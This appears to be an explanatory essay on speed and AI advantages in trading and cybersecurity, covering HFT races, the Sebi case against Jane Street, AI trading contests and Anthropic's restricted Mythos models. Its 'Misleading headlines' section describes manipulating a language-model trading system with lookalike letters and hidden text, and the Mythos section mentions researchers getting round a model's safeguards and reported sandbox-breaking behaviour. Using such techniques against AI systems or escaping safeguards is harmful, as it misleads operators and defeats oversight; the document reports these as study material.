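Some trading profits depend more on speed than on knowledge. When the price of a future on the London stock index jumps, everyone can tell that the shares in the index are briefly too cheap. Traders race to buy them at the old price while the market makers who offered that price rush to cancel, and whoever comes second gets nothing.

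Matteo Aquilina, Eric Budish and Peter O'Neill measured these races in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2022). Ordinary market data includes only successful trades, so it doesn't show which firms lost a race. They obtained all the messages that traders sent to the London Stock Exchange about FTSE 350 shares over 43 trading days in 2015, including failed attempts to buy, sell or cancel. This let them identify cases in which several firms tried to act on the same price at almost the same moment.

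A typical large company's shares had about one race a minute. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second, in which light travels no more than 3 kilometres. They accounted for about 20 per cent of trading volume, and six firms won more than 80 per cent of them.

A race was worth only about £2 on average, but the total for British shares came to around £60 million a year. Aquilina and his co-authors estimated that about $5 billion a year was at stake in share trading worldwide, assuming that other stock markets resemble London's. They left out bonds, currencies and most other assets. Jane Street, Hudson River Trading and Citadel Securities together made almost 13 times that $5 billion in 2025, which suggests that races over share prices are a small part of their business.

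A lead in speed is unusual because its size hardly matters. A trader that is a millionth of a second faster than its rivals profits as much as one that is a whole second faster, so it gains nothing by widening its lead, but it loses all of that profit to a rival that becomes even slightly faster. Firms therefore keep spending on faster equipment, even though this barely improves the accuracy of prices, which slower firms would have corrected a few millionths of a second later.

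A large language model is too slow for such a race because it takes many milliseconds to produce a single word. Someone could use one beforehand to design a faster program, but the winning program has to be simple.

Exchanges could end the races by collecting orders for a fraction of a second and then matching them all at one price, as Budish has proposed. A tiny lead in speed would then no longer decide who gets to trade. Aquilina and his co-authors estimate that removing the races would cut the cost of trading with market makers by 17 per cent. But exchanges earn money by selling fast connections, so they have little reason to make speed less valuable.

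### The Indian case against Jane Street

In April 2024 Jane Street sued Millennium, a rival firm, and two of its own former traders, accusing them of taking a secret trading strategy. During the case it emerged that the strategy involved Indian options and had made about $1 billion in 2023. The parties settled that December, but the publicity had already drawn the attention of the Securities and Exchange Board of India (Sebi), the country's market regulator.

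On 3 July 2025 Sebi issued an interim order that accused Jane Street of manipulating share indices, chiefly Bank Nifty, which tracks the shares of large Indian banks. According to Business Today's *Jane Street vs Sebi* (2026), one part of the firm allegedly bought large quantities of bank shares to push up the index, while another placed bets in the options market. Mint's *SAT to pass order in Jane Street ‘manipulation’ case on 21 October* says these were bets on the index falling. According to Sebi, the firm then sold the shares, the index fell and the options paid out.

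The alleged scheme profited from price impact, which in Kyle's model is a cost that limits what a trader can make. Sebi's order gives the example of 17 January 2024, when Jane Street lost about $7 million on shares and futures but made about $88 million on options. A trader can afford to lose money moving prices if it has a large enough bet elsewhere that depends on those prices. India suited this strategy because trading in Bank Nifty options was hundreds of times larger than trading in the shares behind the index.

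The New Indian Express' *SAT postpones Jane Street hearing to Feb '25* (2026) reports that Sebi examined 21 days on which options expired and found that Jane Street had made a net profit of ₹366.7 billion (about $4.3 billion) in India between January 2023 and March 2025. The firm made more than this on options but lost money on shares and futures. Sebi called ₹48.4 billion (about $565 million) of the profit unlawful and ordered the firm to deposit it. The other 87 per cent may simply be what a skilled trader could earn in a market full of amateurs. The Telegraph India's *SAT halts Jane Street hearing, seeks Sebi’s reply on withheld documents* cites Sebi research which found that 91 per cent of individual traders lost money on futures and options in the year to March 2025, for a total loss of over ₹1 trillion (about $12 billion).

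Jane Street denies manipulation and has called its trading ordinary index arbitrage. If options imply a price of 101 for an index whose shares cost only 100, a trader can buy the shares, use options to bet against the index, and earn the difference whichever way prices move. This arbitrage also involves buying shares while betting on a fall, so that pattern alone does not prove manipulation.

The relative sizes of the two positions are harder for the firm to explain. An arbitrageur needs them to be about equal, or it will lose money when prices move against the larger one. Sebi says that on 17 January 2024 Jane Street's options position was more than seven times as large as its purchases of shares and futures. The firm could still argue that it held the rest of the options for another reason.

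The firm also cites two reviews from late 2024, one by India's National Stock Exchange and one by a department of Sebi. Mint says they reportedly found no proof that the firm's trades had moved the index to benefit its options. Jane Street wants the documents behind Sebi's change of mind and records of who was on the other side of its trades. Sebi replies that those counterparties are irrelevant because it has not accused anyone of colluding with the firm. VCCircle's *Jane Street trying to delay probe, seeking ‘absurd’ amount of data* (2026) reports that Sebi also accuses Jane Street of stalling.

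Sebi's order barred Jane Street from the Indian market immediately, before the firm had given its side. Sebi lifted the ban on 21 July 2025 because the firm had deposited the money. No retailer or AI developer in the earlier cases faced such quick action. A regulator can cut a trader off from a market with a single order, but a court would find it harder to remove Walmart's advantage, which depends on its warehouses.

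Deciding whether the firm broke the law is taking much longer. In September 2025 Jane Street appealed to the Securities Appellate Tribunal, which hears challenges to Sebi's decisions, and the tribunal paused Sebi's hearing. Deccan Chronicle's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026) reports that the firm repeated its denial there in October 2026. On 21 October the tribunal postponed its decision, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal*. That decision concerns only which documents Sebi must hand over. Sebi says its investigation is still under way, and the $565 million remains in escrow.

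## AI models and an AI-focused fund in the stock market

Jane Street and Medallion spent decades building forecasting methods that outsiders cannot use, whereas general AI models are available to almost everyone. Several companies and universities have let these models trade with real or simulated money. So far the models have mostly lost money or shown no sign of an edge.

### Trading contests between AI models

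The best-known contest is Alpha Arena, which the startup Nof1 launched in 2025. In the first season, six models started with $10,000 each and traded cryptocurrencies. According to ForkLog (2025), Alibaba's Qwen3 Max won with $12,231 and DeepSeek's model finished with $10,489. The other four lost more than 40 per cent of their money, and GPT-5 came last with $4,126.

In the next season, eight models traded US technology shares in four two-week contests, with $10,000 each per contest. Business Standard reports that they lost roughly $107,000 of their combined $320,000 and that only 6 of the 32 results were profitable. xAI's Grok 4.20 made money in every contest and gained 12 per cent on average, according to ForkLog (2025), so it apparently accounted for four of the six profitable results.

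With eight models, at least one would usually make a profit by luck alone, though Grok may have been better than the others. If each model had a one-in-three chance of making a profit, and their results were independent, the chance of at least one profit would be 1 − (2/3)⁸, or 96 per cent. The rankings also changed a lot between seasons, but the markets and some of the models changed too. OpenAI's entry rose from last place to second, while Alibaba's dropped out of the top three. In 2026 Alibaba's Qwen came top again, gaining nearly 10 per cent in a six-week currency-trading test by the University of Hong Kong (HKU). DeepSeek, the runner-up in Alpha Arena's first season, lost 15.1 per cent.

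Many of the models traded too often. In one Alpha Arena contest, Grok made 158 trades, while Qwen made 1,418 with the same instructions. If each trade used a tenth of the account and cost 0.1 per cent of the amount traded, Grok's trades would cost 1.6 per cent of its account and Qwen's about 14 per cent. Qwen would then need much better forecasts to earn the same return.

Jim Moran, who writes the blog Flat Circle, tracked 11 such contests. At least one model made money in each, but the median model made money in only two. Moran thinks most contests are too short and noisy to support firm conclusions. The models also lacked a professional firm's private research and efficient execution, and he expects they would do better inside a good hedge fund.

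A successful AI trading bot might also stay hidden. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, says that no AI trading bot he tracks has shown a lasting edge. When one does, he expects "you will not hear about it for a while", because trading on a good strategy pays better than publicising it. Public contests can therefore show that an ordinary customer with a chatbot is unlikely to beat the market, but they are weak evidence of what the best firms can do with the same model.

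### Newer models, and gains that come from the market

Models released since mid-2026 have not clearly done better. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, on the shares of 56 large US companies. The 91 simulations covered three periods: the crash and rebound of 2020, the falling market of 2022, and the rising market from January to November 2026. Every fifth trading day, each model received prices, market indicators and recent headlines, and chose what to buy and sell.

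Wang mainly asked how much of each return was alpha, the part left after adjusting for general market movements. If the market rises by 10 per cent and a portfolio that usually moves 1.2 times as much gains 13 per cent, the market explains 12 percentage points of the gain and the remaining point is alpha. Wang also adjusted for each portfolio's exposure to small companies, growth companies and recent winners. None of the 91 runs had statistically significant alpha, and in the median run these exposures accounted for 78 per cent of the return.

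The models did little better when Wang judged their decisions one by one, comparing each with the same decision about a random share from the same industry on the same day. A run's average decision ranked at the 54th percentile, while chance would give the 50th. The models tended to buy shares with favourable news, but two models that Wang tested without headlines earned returns that were just as good.

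Two runs of the same model that differed only in random seed finished 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart, so a contest that runs each model once can easily rank them in the wrong order.

Wang also found two ways a simulation can show an edge that does not exist. One simple rule was to buy shares after good earnings news and bet against them after bad news. It earned 0.32 per cent per trade when the simulation matched headlines to prices by date, but lost 0.07 per cent when each headline appeared at its actual time of publication. Many headlines had come out after the market closed, so the first version traded on news before it was published. The model may also have read about the test period in its training data. When GPT-5.6 Luna guessed how shares had moved in 2022 without any market data, its guesses had a correlation of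 0.69 with the real movements, compared with 0.25 for periods after its training ended.

None of Wang's six models was its developer's most capable, and a year of returns is too short to detect a small edge. *Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result, but from a simulated account that ran on the system's fixed fallback rules instead of live analysis by AI models. The account gained 34.5 per cent from March to August 2026, while a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index gained 14.4 per cent. The account's largest fall was also deeper than the index fund's.

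Evidence from agents that ordinary people use is less favourable. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) covers 3,505 agents that traded their users' cryptocurrency for 21 days, and a second group that traded mostly in simulated accounts from June to August 2026. Neither group had an edge in predicting which way prices would move, and the second lost money.

Even a model that predicts well can lose money by betting too much. The Straits Times' *Wall Street's AI race is fuelling new fears of crowded trading* describes a test by the investment firm Elm Partners, in which four models bet on US shares and government bonds after reading the next day's *Wall Street Journal* front page. Claude and ChatGPT predicted the direction of prices about as well as elite traders. But all four took far too much risk, with volatility of 20 to 40 per cent when the recommended range was 7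 to 15 per cent.

Suppose a trader starts with $100 and wins 55 out of 100 even-odds bets. If the trader stakes a tenth of its money on each bet, it ends with $100 × 1.1⁵⁵ × 0.9⁴⁵, or about $165. If it makes equally good forecasts but stakes half its money on each bet, it ends with $100 × 1.5⁵⁵ × 0.5⁴⁵, or about 1 cent.

### When many investors use similar models

A trading signal, such as a price pattern that predicts tomorrow's returns, earns less once other investors find it. Firms that use similar models on similar data will probably find it at about the same time. Meng and Chen (2026), in *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, expressed this as a formula for a signal's half-life, the time it takes to lose half of its initial excess return:

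half-life = ln 2 / (*θ* + *δ*)

Here *θ* is the signal's natural rate of decay, and *δ* is the extra decay that AI traders cause by acting on it. The extra decay increases as more investors use AI and as their predictions become more similar. Meng and Chen set *θ* at 0.012 a month, which gives a half-life of 0.693 / 0.012 = 58 months without AI traders. They estimate that a signal took five to seven years to lose half its excess return before AI became widespread, and now takes about 18 months. The 18-month half-life implies a *δ* of about 0.027 a month, more than twice the natural rate.

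A signal that initially earns $10 million a year would earn about $70 million in total if its earnings halved every 58 months, but only $22 million if they halved every 18 months. At the faster rate, a firm would have to find new signals about three times as often to keep its income steady. Faster decay therefore makes each signal less valuable, but favours firms that can find new ones faster than their rivals.

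Meng and Chen's numbers are more precise than their evidence justifies. They report that institutional investors' portfolios became 42 per cent more alike between 2013 and 2024, and 58 per cent more alike among firms that had adopted AI. These were synthetic portfolios, generated to match the statistics of regulatory filings, although The Straits Times presents the result as a finding about real holdings. The half-life of 18 months is also partly an input to their model, because they set its parameters using estimates of how quickly recent signals decayed. They acknowledge that they have not shown that AI caused the decay. Index investing and shared methods of managing risk could also make portfolios more alike.

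Large firms may be better able to find new signals because they own data that newcomers cannot buy. In Hedgeweek's *No, AI isn't lowering the barrier to entry for quant hedge funds*, Amadeo Alentorn of Jupiter Asset Management says that his firm has collected data live for 20 years, so it knows exactly what was available on any past day. Jupiter can therefore avoid the timing error that Wang found. It also has private records of what its own trades cost. Alentorn has an interest in saying that newcomers will struggle. JP Morgan's asset managers are more optimistic, pointing out that AI-assisted coding and rented computing power have made it easier to start a fund.

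Chris Taylor, a researcher at a London trading firm, adds that AI models are poor at producing new trading ideas because their training data contains few good examples. Firms keep their successful research secret, while the internet is full of weak strategies. If he is right, a better general model will not necessarily trade better, but a firm could gain an advantage by training a model on its own successes and failures.

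Traders who use the same AI model can also make the same mistakes, a risk that *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) discusses. If 100 traders each misjudge a share's value by $1, independently of one another, their average error is typically 10 cents. If they all make the same mistake because they use the same model, the average error is $1. A trader with a better model could profit by betting against them, so a lead in AI could be more valuable when many other traders rely on the same ordinary model.

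### Algorithms that learn to trade less aggressively

Similar algorithms may also increase their owners' profits at other investors' expense. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market, based on Kyle's model, in which several traders know an asset's value and trade repeatedly. Each trader was a simple program that learned by trial and error, like the pricing programs that Calvano and his co-authors studied. Without communicating, the programs learned to trade less aggressively on their information and made more than they would have by competing.

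Traders can earn more by trading less, because smaller orders move the price less. In the example of Kyle's model with ten informed traders, each would earn $100,000 instead of about $57,000 if they limited their combined orders to what one of them would place if it were the only informed trader.

The programs learned to hold back in two ways, depending on the market. When there was little random trading and prices were relatively inefficient, they used the price to detect cheating. A large price movement suggested that one of them had traded too much, so they all traded aggressively for a while. This reduced everyone's profits and so discouraged cheating.

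In noisier or more efficient markets, the programs kept their orders small because of a flaw in how they learned. Large orders have more variable results, so a program that tried one at an unlucky moment might lose heavily and never try it again, and so never learn that large orders were profitable on average. Since all the programs made the same mistake, they all earned more. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity".

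A better program could correct the mistake and take profits from the others. Dou and colleagues argue that traders would avoid using one because their rivals would then upgrade too, shrinking everyone's profits. That prospect seems unlikely to deter a trader with a large lead. If its rivals needed a year to catch up, it could earn a great deal in the meantime.

The simulations show that such behaviour is possible, but not that it happens in real markets, and all the simulated traders used identical programs. Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, also objects to the word "collusion", which normally means a secret agreement. Other investors lose the same amount whatever the behaviour is called, but the word could matter in court, as it could for the pricing programs.

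### Misleading headlines

Rivals and critics can attack an algorithm that trades on the news by altering the headlines it reads. Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026), in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, built a trading system that combined price forecasts with a language model's reading of headlines. They then altered headlines about one company on a single day of a 14-month simulation. In some headlines they replaced letters in the company's name with identical-looking letters from another alphabet, so that the system failed to recognise the company. In others they added negative text that the model could read but a person could not see.

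The attack reduced the system's cumulative returns by about 3.5 per cent on average, and in the worst case it cut the annual return by 17.7 percentage points. One bad trade can have such a large effect because it changes how much money the system has for later trades. The system still made a profit overall, so its owner might not notice anything wrong.

An attacker would need to get a new or altered headline into the news that the system reads, which is harder than making the edit. Software can remove hidden text and unusual letters, but it cannot reliably recognise a well-written false story from the words alone. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) therefore recommends checking where a story came from. These checks take time, so a firm may have to give up some of the speed that made automated reading profitable.

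### The Situational Awareness fund

An investor can also try to profit from understanding AI without having AI make the trades. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, became well known in 2024 for *Situational Awareness*, an essay predicting rapid progress in AI. He then started a hedge fund of the same name to invest in companies that would benefit. The fund held shares in memory-chip makers and cloud computing companies, owned a stake in Anthropic and bet against traditional software companies. It contributed to Jane Street's loss in July 2026.

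Protos' *Former FTX member Leopold Aschenbrenner’s $20B AI fund blows up* (2026) reports, citing press accounts of an investor letter, that the fund gained 439 per cent after fees in the first half of 2026. AI shares fell sharply in July. The fund had borrowed heavily, and its banks made margin calls, which are demands for more cash or assets when a borrower's investments lose value.

On 29 July the fund manager Citadel offered to help. (Ken Griffin founded both Citadel and the separate market maker Citadel Securities.) Citadel bought most of Situational Awareness's $16 billion of publicly traded shares in less than 24 hours at a 10 per cent discount, according to The Daily Upside's *Citadel’s Flagship Fund Delivers Standout Gains After Buying Situational’s Distressed Book* (2026). The discount therefore cost the fund up to $1.6 billion.

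The fund lost 65 per cent in the third quarter but was still up 88.5 per cent for the year to September, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* (2026). An investor who put in $100 at the start of January would have had about $539 at the end of June and $189 at the end of September.

Reports of the fund's size differ. The Daily Upside calls it a $24 billion fund, while Protos reports $20 billion of assets in June and $13.7 billion of US holdings in a March regulatory filing. Some of the difference comes from the dates and from whether the total includes private companies. A total that includes assets bought with borrowed money is also a poor guide to how much belonged to investors.

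None of these reports gives exactly how much the fund borrowed, but an example shows why the borrowing mattered. Suppose a fund has $100 of its own capital and borrows $200 to hold $300 of shares, which is three times leverage.

| | Shares | Debt | Fund's own capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $300 | $200 | $100 |
| After prices fall by 20% | $240 | $200 | $40 |
| After selling half the shares to repay debt | $120 | $80 | $40 |
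| After prices return to their original level | $150 | $80 | $70 |

A 20 per cent fall in prices costs the fund 60 per cent of its capital. Its shares are now worth $240, six times its remaining capital, so it must sell half of them to get back to three times. When prices recover completely, the fund is still down 30 per cent. If its lenders had let it keep all its shares, it would have recovered its whole loss. The example assumes that the fund can sell at the market price. If it had to sell all its shares at a 10 per cent discount, it would lose another $24 and have $16 left.

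Prices recovered quickly after the sale to Citadel. Within about a week, CoreWeave, a cloud computing company, had risen 47 per cent, and the memory-chip makers Sandisk and SK Hynix had risen 33 and 19 per cent. Citadel's main fund had been roughly flat in July before the deal but ended the month up 5.9 per cent. The Daily Upside partly credits the purchase for the rebound, since Citadel was under no pressure to sell. Traders who expected a forced sale may have pushed prices down beforehand, which would have worsened the selling fund's position.

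The reports describe Aschenbrenner's own judgements about AI companies, not decisions by a model, so his bets did not test AI-run trading. His returns also don't show how much of the gain came from insight, because anyone who borrowed to buy AI shares while they were rising could have made a large profit. Separating skill from exposure to AI shares would require an analysis like Wang's.

Because Situational Awareness invested with borrowed money, its lenders could force it to sell before its investments recovered, even if Aschenbrenner was right about AI. Unlike Medallion, which made a huge number of small bets, the fund concentrated on one industry, so most of its investments fell at the same time. Without loans, it would have gained much less in the first half of the year, but no bank could have made it sell in July.

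## Claude Mythos: a lead in finding software flaws, shared with a few

General AI models have shown no clear edge in the stock market, but they have become very good at finding software flaws that let attackers break in. In April 2026 Anthropic judged its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, too good at this to release to the public. It shared the model with about 50 organisations instead, and others soon began lobbying for access.

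### Who got Mythos first

The launch announcement, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), names eleven partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use. After that, users would pay $25 per million tokens the model read and $125 per million it wrote.

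Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and had found nearly all of them without human guidance. One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Another was in video software, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Maintainers have since fixed both flaws.

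Anthropic expected other developers to build equally capable models before long, perhaps including some who were less careful about who used them. If defenders got Mythos first, they could find and fix flaws before attackers had anything as good. On the day of the launch, the independent software developer Willison (2026) accepted this reasoning in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

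By June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic then added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to the project, including power, water and healthcare companies and many suppliers whose software other organisations depend on. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency were among the newcomers.

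### The US government's restriction

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. It gave Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners and released Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards against misuse, to the public. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either version. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both versions for everyone that day.

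The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence, and that the same standard would stop almost every new model in the industry. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that weaker models could find the same flaws that Amazon reported Fable had found. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, but it named the models it tested, so Amazon and the government could check its claim.

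On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, about 100 of them according to reports cited in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The remaining restrictions ended on 30 June. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the Commerce Secretary's letter telling Anthropic that it "no longer required" an export licence for the models. Shortly before the restrictions ended, Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear what Anthropic had to do to satisfy the government. Anthropic trained a new filter to block the technique and promised officials earlier access to future models for testing.

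Within hours, the order stopped Anthropic from selling its best models, much as the Indian regulator's order had shut Jane Street out of a market. When it was partly lifted, some American organisations also got access to Mythos 5 a few days before foreign ones. OpenAI was under similar pressure. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) mentions a request that it limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

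### The access rules now

Since October, security teams have applied for one of three levels of access, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) calls Defense, Red Team and Specialized. Individuals can apply only for Defense. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every new applicant for Specialized Access, but existing Glasswing partners move to that level without a new review.

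Anthropic may turn down an organisation because of the legal environment it works in or the risk that someone could force it to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. It can narrow or withdraw access later. Organisations without special access can still use Anthropic's public models to look for flaws in their own code.

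These rules also cover Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic announced in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). OpenAI has taken a similar approach. It limited the cybersecurity features of GPT-6 Astra when it released the model in September, and in November it introduced a specialised version, GPT-6 Cyber. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that only a small number of approved customers could use GPT-6 Cyber at first.

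### How large the lead is

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests AI models on a simulated attack on a computer network. In April, Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. By May, a newer version of Mythos had completed it in 6 of 10 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. On this test, OpenAI matched the original Mythos within weeks of its announcement.

Ten attempts are too few to rank models precisely. If the two versions of Mythos were equally good, the newer one would still get at least six of their nine successes by chance about 18 per cent of the time.

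The value of a higher success rate depends on whether an attacker can try again. In five independent attempts, a model that succeeds 30 per cent of the time has an 83 per cent chance of at least one success, while one that succeeds 60 per cent of the time has a 99 per cent chance. The better model's advantage is much greater if the first failure alerts the victim and prevents further attempts, because it is then twice as likely to get in.

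The Institute estimates that leading Chinese open-weight models trail by four to seven months on cyber tasks, close to their lag in general ability. If that estimate holds, open-weight models should have reached the level of Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. Anthropic forecast in June that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

Most published results for the newest models come from their developers. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested its models on 1,829 flaws that others had already published. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6 per cent of them and Claude Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, found 81.3 per cent, a difference of about 150 flaws. The models' training data may have included information about some of these flaws, so the scores could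 overstate how well the models find new ones.

Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives 78.3 per cent for Mythos 5.1 on the same test, so Opus 5.5 had overtaken the previous Mythos. On a different test, Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3 per cent and GPT-6 Cyber 61 per cent, but the two scores are hard to compare because each company used its own set of tasks.

The best clue to the size of the lead over rivals comes from a security firm that Anthropic does not name. The firm said that one in six of the confirmed flaws Mythos found had been missed by every other frontier model it tested, so the other models had found five in six between them. This is a modest lead for a defender who wants to reduce the number of flaws, but an attacker needs only one. If Mythos finds 60 flaws in a bank's software and the bank fixes the 50 that other models can find, an attacker with Mythos can still exploit the remaining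 ten.

### Selling protection

A company with a lead in finding software flaws could sell protection, suffer fewer losses from hacking than its competitors, or attack those competitors. Anthropic and OpenAI have both chosen to sell protection.

Noahpinion's *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money*, by the economist Noah Smith, explains why this could be extremely profitable. If attackers use a powerful model, defenders need one at least as good, and attackers then need a better one to get past them, so both sides have to keep buying. Smith thinks the sums could be enormous, because a hacker who defeated modern security could empty accounts at several large banks. Even if attackers never got the best models, defenders would pay to find their own flaws first. He expects similar races in other contests, such as trading and lawsuits.

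Here are some invented figures for what a bank might expect to lose to hackers each year:

| | Attackers use last year's model | Attackers use the newest model |
|---|---|---|
| Bank uses last year's model | $30 million | $100 million |
| Bank uses the newest model | $20 million | $40 million |
| Most the bank would pay to upgrade | $10 million | $60 million |

The upgrade is worth six times as much to the bank once attackers also have the newest model, as expected from Smith's argument. By keeping Mythos away from attackers, Anthropic reduces how much defenders would pay for it.

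A developer can charge close to $60 million only if it has no competitor. If a second developer offers an equally good model, competition pushes the price down towards the cost of running it. If the second model is slightly worse and leaves the bank with expected losses of $45 million, the developer of the better one can charge at most $5 million more, so the bank keeps most of the $60 million.

A short lead also leaves a developer little time to earn money from it. At $60 million a year, this bank would pay about $8 million over seven weeks without a competitor. Anthropic may have earned less than its lead was worth, because its partners were using free credits while OpenAI was catching up.

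Prices have fallen since then, which does not suggest a monopoly. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, 68 per cent less than Mythos Preview. A security team that used a billion input tokens and 200 million output tokens would have paid $50,000 at the April price, compared with $16,000 now. Competition may not be the only reason, since newer models may also be cheaper to run. But Fable 5.2, which anyone can use, has the same price, so Anthropic does not charge extra per token for the restricted abilities.

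Smith's claim that customers have to keep buying is better supported. Mozilla has used successive Claude models all year to find flaws in its Firefox browser. One of its engineers says that each round left fewer and subtler flaws, yet Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results by Mozilla's measures. OpenAI's researchers also used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla rated high severity, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*.

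Mozilla is also an early user of GPT-6 Cyber, as are Cisco and Palo Alto Networks, two of the first Glasswing partners. Customers with both models can compare prices and switch. But if each model finds flaws that the other misses, a cautious customer will pay for both, and neither seller has to match the other's price exactly. Smith expected a few top developers to take the profits, rather than one, so OpenAI's quick response is consistent with his prediction. The prediction would be less likely to hold if open-weight models became good enough for most defenders.

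That could happen while access remains restricted, because a defender only needs a model at least as good as the attackers'. If attackers have only open-weight models, any model a few months ahead of those could be enough. A bank with billions at stake may still want the best model available, in case a criminal or a foreign state has a better one than expected.

### When the supplier also sells the finished product

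Developers can earn more by selling a complete security service than by charging for tokens. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Anthropic added Mythos 5 to Claude Security, which scans a business customer's code, reports flaws and suggests repairs. The customer never gives Mythos instructions directly, so it would be difficult to use the service for attacks. *OpenAI to unveil GPT-6 Cyber model* (Forlini, 2026) describes OpenAI pairing its own model with a product, as it paired GPT with ChatGPT.

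This puts the developers in competition with some of their customers. Under the October rules, a security company can apply for its own staff to use Anthropic's restricted models on a client's code. It can register its interest in selling clients a scanner built on that access, but it cannot yet apply to do so. Anthropic said in August, however, that it was working with some partners to build Mythos into their products. A company outside that group might have to sell a scanner running on a weaker model while Anthropic sells one that runs on Mythos 5.2.

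Anthropic has a safety reason for the delay, because a product that lets strangers give Mythos instructions could help attackers. The delay would look more like foreclosure if it continued for products that return only a list of repairs, since Claude Security does much the same. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes the resulting power as new to the industry, where competitive advantage used to come mainly from talent, data and infrastructure.

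### Suffering fewer losses

A company that merely uses Mythos can gain by being hacked less often than its competitors. Anthropic suggests that cybercrime might cost the world about $500 billion a year, though it says the figure is hard to estimate. That is less than half of one per cent of world GDP, so even complete protection would save most companies little.

The average doesn't show how unevenly the losses fall. Suppose a bank makes $1 billion in profit a year and has a 2 per cent chance each year of a break-in that would cost it $1 billion. Halving that risk cuts its expected loss from $20 million a year to $10 million, which on average saves it 1 per cent of its profit. But if a competitor suffers the break-in, that competitor loses a year's profit and perhaps many of its customers, some of whom will move to the safer bank.

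Many of the repairs also protect a partner's competitors. When the maintainers of Linux fix a flaw that a partner found, every company that installs the update benefits. The partner keeps an advantage only in its own private software, or until others install the repair. Suppose Mythos finds a flaw today and attackers' models will find it in five months. A company that installs the repair within a month has four months to spare, but one that takes eight months is exposed for three.

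Such delays are common enough that Anthropic considers checking, reporting and repairing flaws the main bottleneck, now that finding them is so cheap. OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, covered 948 potential flaws and cost $1.2 million, according to press reports summarised in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026). That is under $1,300 per potential flaw. A company that has weaker AI but fixes flaws quickly may therefore be safer than a Glasswing partner with a long list of unfixed ones.

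### Attacking competitors

A company could also use its lead to read a competitor's plans or shut down the competitor's website during the busiest week of the year. This would create no wealth, and the attacker would gain much less than the victim lost if most of the victim's customers waited or bought from a third company. It would also be a crime, and an established company has far more to lose from being caught than an anonymous thief.

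Mythos users would have to hide such an attack from both the victim and Anthropic, which normally keeps users' data for 30 days to check for misuse. AI developers have more opportunity for such attacks, since they can run their models without safeguards before anyone else has them. But a developer caught robbing or sabotaging other companies would probably lose the customers whose payments fund its chips, and a government could again withdraw the developer's models within an afternoon.

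Governments have fewer such restraints, because their spies already break into foreign networks. Anthropic has promised US agencies early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security. The stated purpose is testing, and there is no public evidence that the agencies have used Mythos to help American companies. But early access lets the US government learn what a new model can do before its rivals do.

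### Banks with and without access

Banks had more reason than most to worry about being left out. In the week of the Glasswing launch, the US Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called Wall Street leaders to an urgent meeting to make sure banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). JPMorganChase was the only bank among the named launch partners, although other large banks got access later.

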